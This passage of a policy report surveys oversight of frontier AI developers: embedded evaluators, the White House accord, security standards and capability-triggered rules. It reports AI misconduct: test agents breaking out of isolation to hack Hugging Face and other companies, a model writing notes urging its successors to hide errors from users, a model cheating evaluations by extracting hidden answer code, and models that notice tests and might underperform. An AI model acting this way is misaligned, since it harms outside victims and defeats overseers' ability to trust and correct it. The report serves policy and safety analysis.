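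Industry fees pay for much of the supervision of utilities and banks. But unlike AI companies, a utility or a bank cannot choose its inspectors, dismiss them or end the inspections.

### METR's team at Anthropic

In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators without waiting for other companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported on 15 October that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic reasons that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, but it can show the evidence to outsiders who then publish their conclusions. It also wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company.

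METR's team at Anthropic has six people. They have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask them to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR may then publicly describe what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

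Some of Anthropic's other evaluators get more limited information but can still publish without permission. Others, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish. So far only METR has both near-employee access and the right to publish, so this kind of outside scrutiny depends on one organisation.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station at big banks. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes a security consultant, Jacob Krell, who thinks the comparison works against the company. He says banks get large teams, while six people who must read a laboratory's internal documents and design their own tests will leave much of it unreviewed. He is right that banks get larger teams, given the 65 examiners at JPMorgan. But those examiners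 missed a warning that was already in their reports, so a larger team would not necessarily be enough. METR's people can choose what to look at, and Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment.

METR does not seem to depend on Anthropic for its survival. It announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. But any outsider with an employee's access to a frontier laboratory is another person for a spy to target. In 2026 attackers stole one of METR's keys for using public models, and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

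### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a defined task:

- Apollo is looking for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them.
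- METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will examine the inner workings of models during training.

Apollo will be able to read training records, including the model's reasoning and the rewards it received, and to question copies of the model saved partway through training. This access is valuable because someone who saw only the finished model might never learn how it behaved in training. OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, began to leave notes advising its future versions to hide errors from the user, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

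Apollo's terms are much tighter than METR's at Anthropic. Its six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. Apollo can examine only agreed claims about particular models and periods. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee worried about a dangerous experiment would therefore have to reveal that worry to OpenAI to discuss it properly with Apollo.

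Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. These rules protect Apollo's right to disagree in public, and Apollo treats its freedom to explain the limits of its work as essential. The rules don't help Apollo find anything that OpenAI has left outside the agreed scope.

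Critics say this is not what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside investigations of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety employees, so he had reason to be angry with the company, but he also knew better than most outsiders what evaluators need to see. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

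*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the programme falls short of the pledge. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

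METR now works at both companies and can compare them, which Hadshar and Davidson hoped rivals would do for each other. It will see much less at OpenAI, where it can set its own priorities but only within one training run and the access OpenAI has agreed to.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories agreed to four layers of control, which Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) sets out:

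1. Internal controls during training and deployment, which track whether models behave as intended in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether this monitoring works and fixes the problems it finds.
3. Outside auditors who independently assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that reads the audit reports and makes sure managers act on them.

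American law requires a similar structure for company accounts, with internal controls, an outside auditor and an independent audit committee. But a federal oversight board inspects those auditors, and an executive who knowingly certifies false statements can go to prison. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the accord is one page long and has no penalties, and that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign.

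The signatories agreed to deadlines at a meeting with officials on 3 December. They promised that by 31 December 2026 they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they would introduce the controls. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The promise about boards was softer. The White House, quoted by CNA, said the companies "will aim to" have a committee meet by the same date to review compliance.

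A company could meet all of these deadlines with a weak auditor. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, and the published accounts of the four layers do not specify what the auditor may see or whether anyone outside the company will read the report. Only the board committee is supposed to make managers fix a problem, and its members have a duty to the company's shareholders. They might take an alarming audit seriously for fear of a lawsuit, or discount it for fear of losing the lead to a competitor.

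The administration may also leave the standards to the industry by letting the leading companies set up a self-regulatory organisation, Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. American stockbrokers have one, which can fine them and expel them from the business. It has these powers because federal law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join, and because the Securities and Exchange Commission can overrule it. A similar body for AI would need a law to give it the same powers.

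### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump assigned the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, to follow up on the accord. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The force had no statutory authority or budget when Trump named its leaders. It answers to him and his chief of staff.

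The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, so its 120 days end on 12 February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the meeting discussed no new laws or rules. The members agreed to commission a report from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Their leaders had already warned companies that they would not tolerate late reporting of incidents or inadequate corrective action. The first incident they took up involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

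Michael, whose memo labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Anthropic would be reporting its own failures to him. A company in that position might well report only what outsiders are likely to discover anyway, and the Force cannot punish it for withholding information.

The Force's members have more power than the Force itself. According to Stan, the FTC investigation that Ferguson opened into OpenAI and Anthropic also covers METR. Having to defend itself against the FTC may make METR more careful about what it puts in writing, but it could also use the inquiry to show that its work is sound.

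### State laws on audits

Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits, and California has new laws on auditors. California had dropped an audit requirement from SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier developers, before passing it. The law relied instead on published safety plans, reports of serious incidents to the state's emergency office, and whistleblower protections.

Unlike the accord, a law requiring audits can bring legal consequences for companies that skip them. A state can also sue when something goes wrong. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, which the state's attorney general described as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. But Congress could soon override state audit requirements, as both Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act would do.

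### Access, power and publicity

The arrangements differ mainly in whether the overseer depends on the company and what happens after it finds a problem.

| Arrangement | Who employs the overseer | Access | Power to stop work | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear resident inspectors | NRC | Equivalent to regular employees | The NRC can order a shutdown | The NRC publishes inspection reports |
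| Bank examiners | Federal Reserve or OCC | All records and staff | Their agencies can ban practices or limit growth | None for examinations, which are confidential |
| METR at Anthropic | METR | Close to that of risk staff | None | METR will publish, with limited redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Apollo Research | Agreed models, records and staff | None | Two reports, with redactions of confidential material |
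| Auditors under the accord | An outside firm that the company hires | Not specified | None; a board committee follows up | None among the four layers |
| Super Intelligence Force | Federal government | Whatever companies report | None of its own | None announced |

The state laws would add a legal duty to the kind of audit that the accord leaves to the companies' goodwill.

Bank examiners can force changes but must keep their findings secret. METR cannot force changes, but it can publish its findings, which gives it some influence. If its report contradicted what Anthropic had told customers about its safeguards, the FTC would have evidence for a deception case. A warning about an immediate danger might lead the Commerce Department to act as it did in June, this time with evidence from people who had examined the model from inside the company.

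However, METR would need time to write the report, and officials would need time to read it. An NRC inspector who sees a reactor in trouble can call a regional office that has the legal power to shut it down that day. METR's six people could call Anthropic's managers, but if the managers disagreed, no government official would have a clear legal duty to respond if METR called them next.

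## Mandatory security standards for frontier developers

Evaluations, pre-release reviews and release bans work through the developer, so they do little to stop someone who has stolen a dangerous model's weights from using them. Cheng and Katzke's list of controls therefore includes compulsory security measures.

### Theft, sabotage and escape

A state or criminal group that stole a frontier model's weights could run the model without the developer's filters, retrain it to stop refusing requests, and benefit from the developer's training without paying for it. Know-how is harder to guard than weights. A company can keep the weights in a few protected places, but a later report by the research organisation RAND points out that the techniques behind a model are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

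An employee could sabotage a model without stealing anything, by corrupting the training data, weakening the safeguards or giving the model the kind of secret loyalty that Hadshar and Davidson fear. Controls on copying files would not catch this. Security rules that a company enforces on itself are weakest against sabotage by its own leaders.

AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser, can also access systems they don't have permission to use. The danger then comes from the company's own model, and the victim may be someone outside the company.

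### RAND's five levels

The usual scale for AI security comes from a 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. They identified 38 distinct attack methods and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-authored the report. They then defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker that a company at that level could probably stop.

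| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

The security levels are defined by the attackers a company can stop, so a company can drop a level without changing its defences. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make weaker attackers more capable. Defences that stopped criminals in 2024 may fail against criminals using a model that is good at hacking.

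No company's security level is public, as a speaker noted in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. The speaker could offer only a personal estimate. Outsiders have to rely on incidents, which are poor evidence. For example, Semafor's anonymous sources feared that a China-linked organisation had gained access to Mythos, but an organisation can have access to a model without possessing its weights. Companies have a good reason not to publish their levels, since a low one would help thieves choose a target, but they could still report them confidentially to a regulator.

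### Why the highest levels need government help

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 attempt to turn Level 5 into requirements for data centres, assumes attackers with "expertise years ahead of the public state of the art". Even a company that hired the best private experts would not know some of the methods it had to stop. Intelligence agencies know more of these methods, and can sometimes warn a company that a particular foreign service is targeting it.

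Government agencies can also vet staff more thoroughly than companies can. An employer can check references and criminal records, but it cannot search intelligence files for an applicant's contact with foreign spy agencies. Vetting would give the government some influence over whom a company employs. Only a government can lawfully retaliate against foreign hackers, because American law forbids private companies from breaking into an attacker's computers.

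Nevo proposes a national sprint to reach security level 5. The government could help without a takeover, and Hadshar and Davidson thought it could protect several separate companies. Government help would not make them invulnerable. The NSA itself lost hacking tools to an unidentified group, which began publishing them in 2016.

Some members of Congress have considered going further. In June 2025, Representative Darin LaHood introduced a bill for an NSA "AI Security Playbook". According to Congress.wiki (2025), the playbook would have examined when security might require heavy government involvement and included a contingency plan for building highly secure, government-run AI systems. That would have been a first step towards the kind of project Aschenbrenner predicted.

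### The American rule for defence contractors

Congress passed a narrower set of rules in the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, the yearly defence policy law, which took effect on 18 December 2025. Section 1513 requires the Defense Secretary to write a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI systems that the Pentagon acquires, and to make it binding through the department's contracting rules. According to the full text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the framework covers model weights, source code, training methods and training data. It applies to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such a system under an agreement with the Pentagon, including cloud providers.

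The framework must deal with insider threats, tampering, theft and compromised supplies, and give priority to the most capable systems. Its strictest tier must provide protection similar to that of "national security systems", the computers the government uses for purposes such as intelligence and military command. The section does not mention RAND's levels, but this tier is clearly meant to defend against attackers near the top of that scale.

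The rule's weakness is that it applies only to systems the Pentagon acquires, so it may not protect a model still in training that the Pentagon has not bought. A company can also avoid the rule by refusing defence work. Hegseth's campaign to remove Anthropic from Pentagon systems therefore weakened the government's influence over the security of a developer whose models the Commerce Department considered dangerous enough to restrict in June. If the NSA's reported use of Mythos continues, the rule would still cover that model.

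Progress has been slow. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the law sets no deadline for putting the framework into effect and requires only a status update to Congress by 16 June 2026. Elevate's *AI Framework for CMMC*, a guide for contractors written after that date, describes the framework as still under development.

The Pentagon is supposed to build the framework onto the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, its existing scheme for checking contractors' cyber defences. But it paused the scheme's next phase in mid-July 2026, according to Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026). That phase would have required many contractors to undergo outside assessments. For now, Elevate says, contractors must assess themselves against 110 requirements.

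Contractors who exaggerate their security take a legal risk. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Justice Department settled throughout 2025 with companies that had accepted security terms without doing enough to meet them. These settlements can recover the government's money but can't undo the theft of model weights.

Section 6601 of the same act requires the NSA to publish guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states. Companies may help write it but do not have to follow it, and the NSA may classify it, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025). The guidance resembles LaHood's playbook, but Congress left out the contingency plan for government-run systems.

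A developer that sells nothing to the Pentagon therefore has no duties under either section. Congress could change that in next year's defence act. The House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

### Europe's questions about security

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to ensure "adequate cybersecurity", in the European Commission's wording, regardless of who buys the models. This wording gives the AI Office a good deal of room to decide what is adequate.

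The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August, so 24 August is more likely.

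Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model. This covers a model that copies its own weights out of the company, as well as the usual concern about human thieves. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then impose a fine.

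Virkkunen did not name the companies at first. In October Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests for information after the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). These requests do not set a security standard, but the answers should let the AI Office compare the companies' defences. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, the office has only about 125 staff for all its work, and a lead negotiator of the AI Act calls that nowhere near enough.

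### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI called it an unprecedented security incident (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). METR later investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

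A company could have fully protected its weights and still had this breach. The agents only had to reach other people's computers from where they were running, which didn't require moving OpenAI's weights. Some defences against weight theft would also have helped here, since strict limits on outgoing traffic make it harder to attack outside systems. But a company might apply those limits only to the computers that store the weights, and leave a looser network for tests and everyday agent work.

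A standard for agents would need different rules, requiring companies to keep tests off real networks, record what agents do, and have somebody ready to stop them. Google and Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a test, after finding information online and guessing credentials. Anthropic's models had also breached three organisations during tests.

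The American provisions barely address break-ins by an AI system itself. Section 6601 concerns hostile states. Section 1513 includes monitoring and incident reports, but the dangers it lists come mainly from people who steal or tamper with a system. The Pentagon could interpret the section's general aim of reducing risks "from the use of such technologies" to include a system's own actions. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, called for containment rules in the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The White House accord covers such break-ins, but it is voluntary.

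The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that European rules cover AI that acts outside human control, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about their incidents before making them public. Four members of the European Parliament say the rules do not apply during testing, but Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier says the Commission can enforce them from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Even if Regnier is right, the rules might not cover an escape that harmed only companies outside Europe.

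### What strict security costs

Strict security slows research, because staff need permission to move data, use new software or see each other's work. Section 1513 requires the Defense Secretary to weigh slower development against the security benefits. Suppose a company leads its nearest foreign rival by six months, and security makes its research 20 per cent slower. After a year it has done 9.6 months' work, and its lead has shrunk to 3.6 months. If a theft would erase the whole lead, even perfect security would preserve more of it on average only if the chance of theft that year would otherwise have been above 40 per cent.

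This crude calculation leaves out what a thief might do with the model, which is a stronger argument for security than the race is. It also overstates the loss from a theft, since the thief would still lack the know-how to build the next model.

Foreign researchers would bear much of the burden. The US government normally gives security clearances only to its own citizens, so a rule that required clearances would exclude foreign staff, much as the June export order did at Anthropic. A company could exclude fewer of them by requiring clearances only for the few people who can copy the weights. But this would not protect know-how, because the company would also have to control who attends meetings and reads research notes.

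Strict security would also limit what outsiders can see. The European requests call for both tight security and good access for evaluators, who are themselves targets for spies. Congress.wiki's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025) warns that classified guidance under the Senate version of the playbook bill could shut out small companies and independent researchers. American export controls delayed the EU's tests of Mythos by months, and an anonymous EU official told AFP that this could happen again.

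Finally, a company that relied on the NSA to identify its attackers could not easily check whether the agency was right. It might accept expensive security measures, or fire an employee, based on evidence it was not allowed to see. It would also be reluctant to challenge the NSA on other matters, including whether its next model counts as a covered frontier model under Trump's June order.

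## Rules that tighten as capabilities rise

Strict security, inspectors and release bans are expensive and cause delays, and most AI models are not dangerous enough to justify them. A government can avoid imposing them on everyone by deciding in advance which measures will apply at each level of danger. Each level needs a trigger, which may be a threshold for measured capability, computing power or revenue, or a serious incident. People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on such rules, because the strict ones impose little burden until they are triggered.

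### If-then commitments

AI companies were the first to try rules that tighten as capabilities rise. From late 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks that linked stronger safeguards to particular capabilities. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked on the idea with METR, explained it to policymakers in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay release or further development until they are.

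Karnofsky's main example was a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. He imagined a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The trigger, which he called a tripwire, would be a model that gave this person a substantial chance (for instance, more than 10 per cent) of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer could then offer the model only in ways that reliably stopped a determined user from getting the advice. It would also have to store the weights securely enough that terrorists were very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that could not do both should not even keep the model.

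Testers can't run the most direct experiment, so they use easier substitutes, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is probably far from the tripwire. Because the substitutes are rough, Karnofsky suggested leaving a buffer by starting safeguards when tests show that the capability is near. A few months later, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed six capabilities that might serve as tripwires.

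These papers are now out of date. In 2024 Karnofsky thought that even the best models were not close to any proposed tripwire, and that regulators might be able to turn proven commitments into rules in about two years. OpenAI has since announced that a model has reached the top level of the company's cyber scale, and Congress has not passed such a rule.

Soft nationalization would also change what happens when a model reaches a capability threshold. The companies promised safeguards that they would choose and run themselves. If reaching the threshold instead leads to more state control, the company has a strong reason to dispute the measurement of its model's capabilities.

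### Computing power and revenue

Computing power is the easiest thing to measure, because a developer can estimate it before training begins. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the EU and 10²⁶ under California's SB 53, so the developer of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations has the extra duties in the EU but none under the Californian law.

A fixed computing threshold gradually covers models that nobody worries about. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, above the EU threshold, though newer models far surpass it. The EU lets developers argue that a model above the threshold is harmless. Missing a dangerous model is the more serious error, and it becomes more likely as developers learn to get the same ability from less computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a social media post by a METR employee who thinks much of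 the speed-up in AI research comes from such efficiency gains. If the same ability needed only a third as much computing power each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in a little over two years, well below California's threshold. The European Commission can partly solve this by designating models below its threshold, but it has to notice them first.

California adds a revenue trigger, with heavier duties for developers that earn more than $500 million a year. Revenue indicates which developers can afford to comply, but it is a poor guide to danger. The trigger can burden a rich company whose model is unremarkable, and it misses a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell yet. Anthropic's June framework covers such a laboratory by accepting research spending above $1 billion as an alternative to the revenue test. A small group that adapts a downloaded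 model for hacking would still fall below both limits.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure based on the model itself. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* recommends tracking how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text it has not seen. The score is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. On OpenAI's main dataset GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, equivalent to a typical probability of 37 per cent (e^−0.99). GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 40 per cent. Below 0.8, or 45 per cent, OpenAI saw what it calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. Pachocki wants developers to agree on scores that none of them will go below until they can monitor their models better.

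Small differences in this score apparently correspond to large differences in ability, and nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score. It therefore works better as a signal to stop and test than as a measure of a particular danger. Pachocki himself also noted that companies use different datasets and that the score leaves out gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's own curve but pointing out that the score does not capture what models learn later through reinforcement learning. A regulator could make the scores comparable with a common dataset, but would have to keep it secret so that nobody trained on it.

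### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" level

Measuring the dangerous ability directly avoids these detours. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for such abilities. At "High", the company must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it deploys a model. At "Critical", it must have them during development too. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

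- it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help;
- it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to the model's training. OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had reached the Critical level, which is the kind of buffer Karnofsky had recommended.

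OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the classification on 1 September, making GPT-6 Astra the first model at that level. The model had scored 100 per cent on a public test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI suspected that some answers had been in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in Google's V8 browser software. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

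In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a jailbreak test, compared with 59 per cent for Sol, so other layers of protection had to deal with the rest. OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and decided whether the safeguards were enough. No public evidence suggests that it got the classification wrong, but a government rule triggered by capability would need someone other than OpenAI to do at least one of those jobs.

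A model that has memorized a test can set off a capability trigger without having the ability. A trigger can also fail to go off because testers have not found the prompts or tools that bring out an ability. Even a correct result may come late, because testers can confirm an ability only once the model has it. The threshold may also be in the wrong place. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the July attack on Hugging Face, was only at the High level, where the framework's requirements focused on deployment, but the attack happened during internal testing.

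### Waiting for an incident

That attack led to more change at OpenAI than any earlier score had. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to better isolate its systems, and delayed some larger runs for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the attack and the early evidence about Astra as its two reasons for urgency.

An incident is strong evidence that a model can do harm, but a rule triggered by incidents works only if someone notices them. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and made it public before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Such a rule also gives companies a reason to look less carefully for incidents or to describe a breach as minor. It can treat a model as unusually dangerous when the fault was a careless network setup, and it comes too late if the first serious incident is a catastrophe.

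A lack of incidents is hard to interpret too. METR (2026) found it reassuring that Sol's bad behaviour was obvious enough for OpenAI to catch. It warned that if later models showed much less bad behaviour, they might have learned to avoid detection.

### Three estimates for one model

The same METR evaluation from June shows how hard it is to measure a capability as a single number. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Its testers could not settle on a figure for Sol because the result depended on how they scored attempts in which the model cheated, and Sol cheated more than any public model they had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

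Suppose a law imposed stricter rules on any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, or about three working days.

| How METR counts cheating | Best estimate | 95 per cent interval | Best estimate above 24 hours? | Can testers rule out more than 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its normal method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No | No |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes | No |
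| As success | Over 270 hours | None given | Yes | No |

The rules would not cover Sol under METR's normal scoring method, but they would under either alternative. The burden of proof matters as much as the scoring. If the rules applied whenever testers could not rule out 24 hours, Sol would trigger them under all three estimates. If officials had to show with 95 per cent confidence that a model was above 24 hours, the first two estimates would not be enough, because their intervals begin at 5 and 13 hours. The third is too far outside the range of METR's tasks to be reliable.

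Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* equates 270 hours with nearly seven weeks of full-time work. A model that steals the answer has not done seven weeks of programming, but finding a way into a hidden file is a hacking skill, so a security trigger should count it. Under the normal method, a model scores lower the more it cheats. If a law relied on that method, a developer could stay under the limit by not fixing the cheating.

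METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the general trend and on other test results that OpenAI had supplied. This was a reasonable judgement, but a company could easily challenge it in court if heavy restrictions depended on it. OpenAI also had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions based on confidential information, though METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

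### An illustrative ladder

The following ladder is an invented example. No government has adopted it, and its numbers are only there to make it definite.

| Step | Trigger | Who decides | Condition for stepping down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reporting of training plans, test results and incidents | A planned run above 10²⁶ operations, or more than $1 billion a year spent on AI research | Nobody; the rule applies automatically | Two years below both limits |
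| 2. Government review of up to 30 days before release or wide internal use | Testers cannot rule out that the model, without safeguards, meets a published danger threshold; or a model breaks into outside computers | The director of CAISI, with written reasons | Two independent teams rule out the danger, and the company fixes the cause of any break-in |
| 3. Embedded overseers with a veto over training and release | Testers confirm that the model meets the threshold; or a second break-in happens within a year | An overseer for 72 hours, then the Commerce Secretary for up to 45 days, then a federal judge | For a year, the company's monitoring catches nearly all the violations that overseers secretly plant |
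| 4. Direct state control of the training run, with the company still privately owned | The company loses track of a copy of such a model, or defies a veto | The President, with approval from Congress within 30 days | Control lapses after 90 days unless Congress renews it |

The second step requires only doubt, but the third requires a positive finding, because a month's delay does limited harm if the doubt is misplaced, whereas a veto over training could ruin a company. The ladder uses several kinds of trigger, rather than a single score like METR's, so that a model that does not set off one may still set off another.

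Events at OpenAI over the summer provide a rough test of this design. The July break-in would have put the company on the second step. If the 30-day review of Astra had started on 7 August, it would have ended on 6 September, five days after OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient. The review would have added little to the delays OpenAI chose for itself. The company would have reached the third step on 1 September, when most of Astra's training was presumably already done.

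The veto would therefore have mattered mainly for the next model. OpenAI released its first High-level cyber model in February, seven months before it declared Astra Critical. A government could easily take that long to recruit and vet overseers if it started only when a model reached the level that required them, so it would need to have them ready one level earlier. For the same reason, Congress would have to pass the rules for every level at once.

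The conditions for stepping down are the weakest part. A year without incidents proves little about a model that may be hiding its behaviour, so the third step uses planted violations, but these cover only the violations that overseers can think of. The fourth step might be impossible to leave if AI was close to human-level ability by then.

### Secret thresholds and models that notice tests

The threshold in Trump's June order is classified. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to tune a model to score just below the line, and avoids telling foreign states what American agencies fear most. But it also prevents a company from predicting when it will reach a trigger and having its safeguards ready, which Karnofsky claimed as one of the benefits of if-then commitments. A developer in the June framework can ask about a model it is already building, but by then it is rather late to start hiring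 security staff. OpenAI's two conditions for the Critical level show that a government could publish the threshold and keep only the test questions secret.

Some models may also recognise that they are being tested. METR saw Sol reason substantially about the evaluation environment. Pachocki expects this awareness to grow and current methods of auditing a model's alignment to become less effective, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. A model that knew a strong result would trigger tighter rules might deliberately do badly, and its developer might prefer not to investigate. METR did not report that Sol had deliberately done badly. The usual remedy is for skilled researchers to try hard to get the best performance out of the model. For hidden misbehaviour, METR thinks outsiders need deep access to a company's internal systems, because a test before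 release cannot establish whether a model is hiding something.

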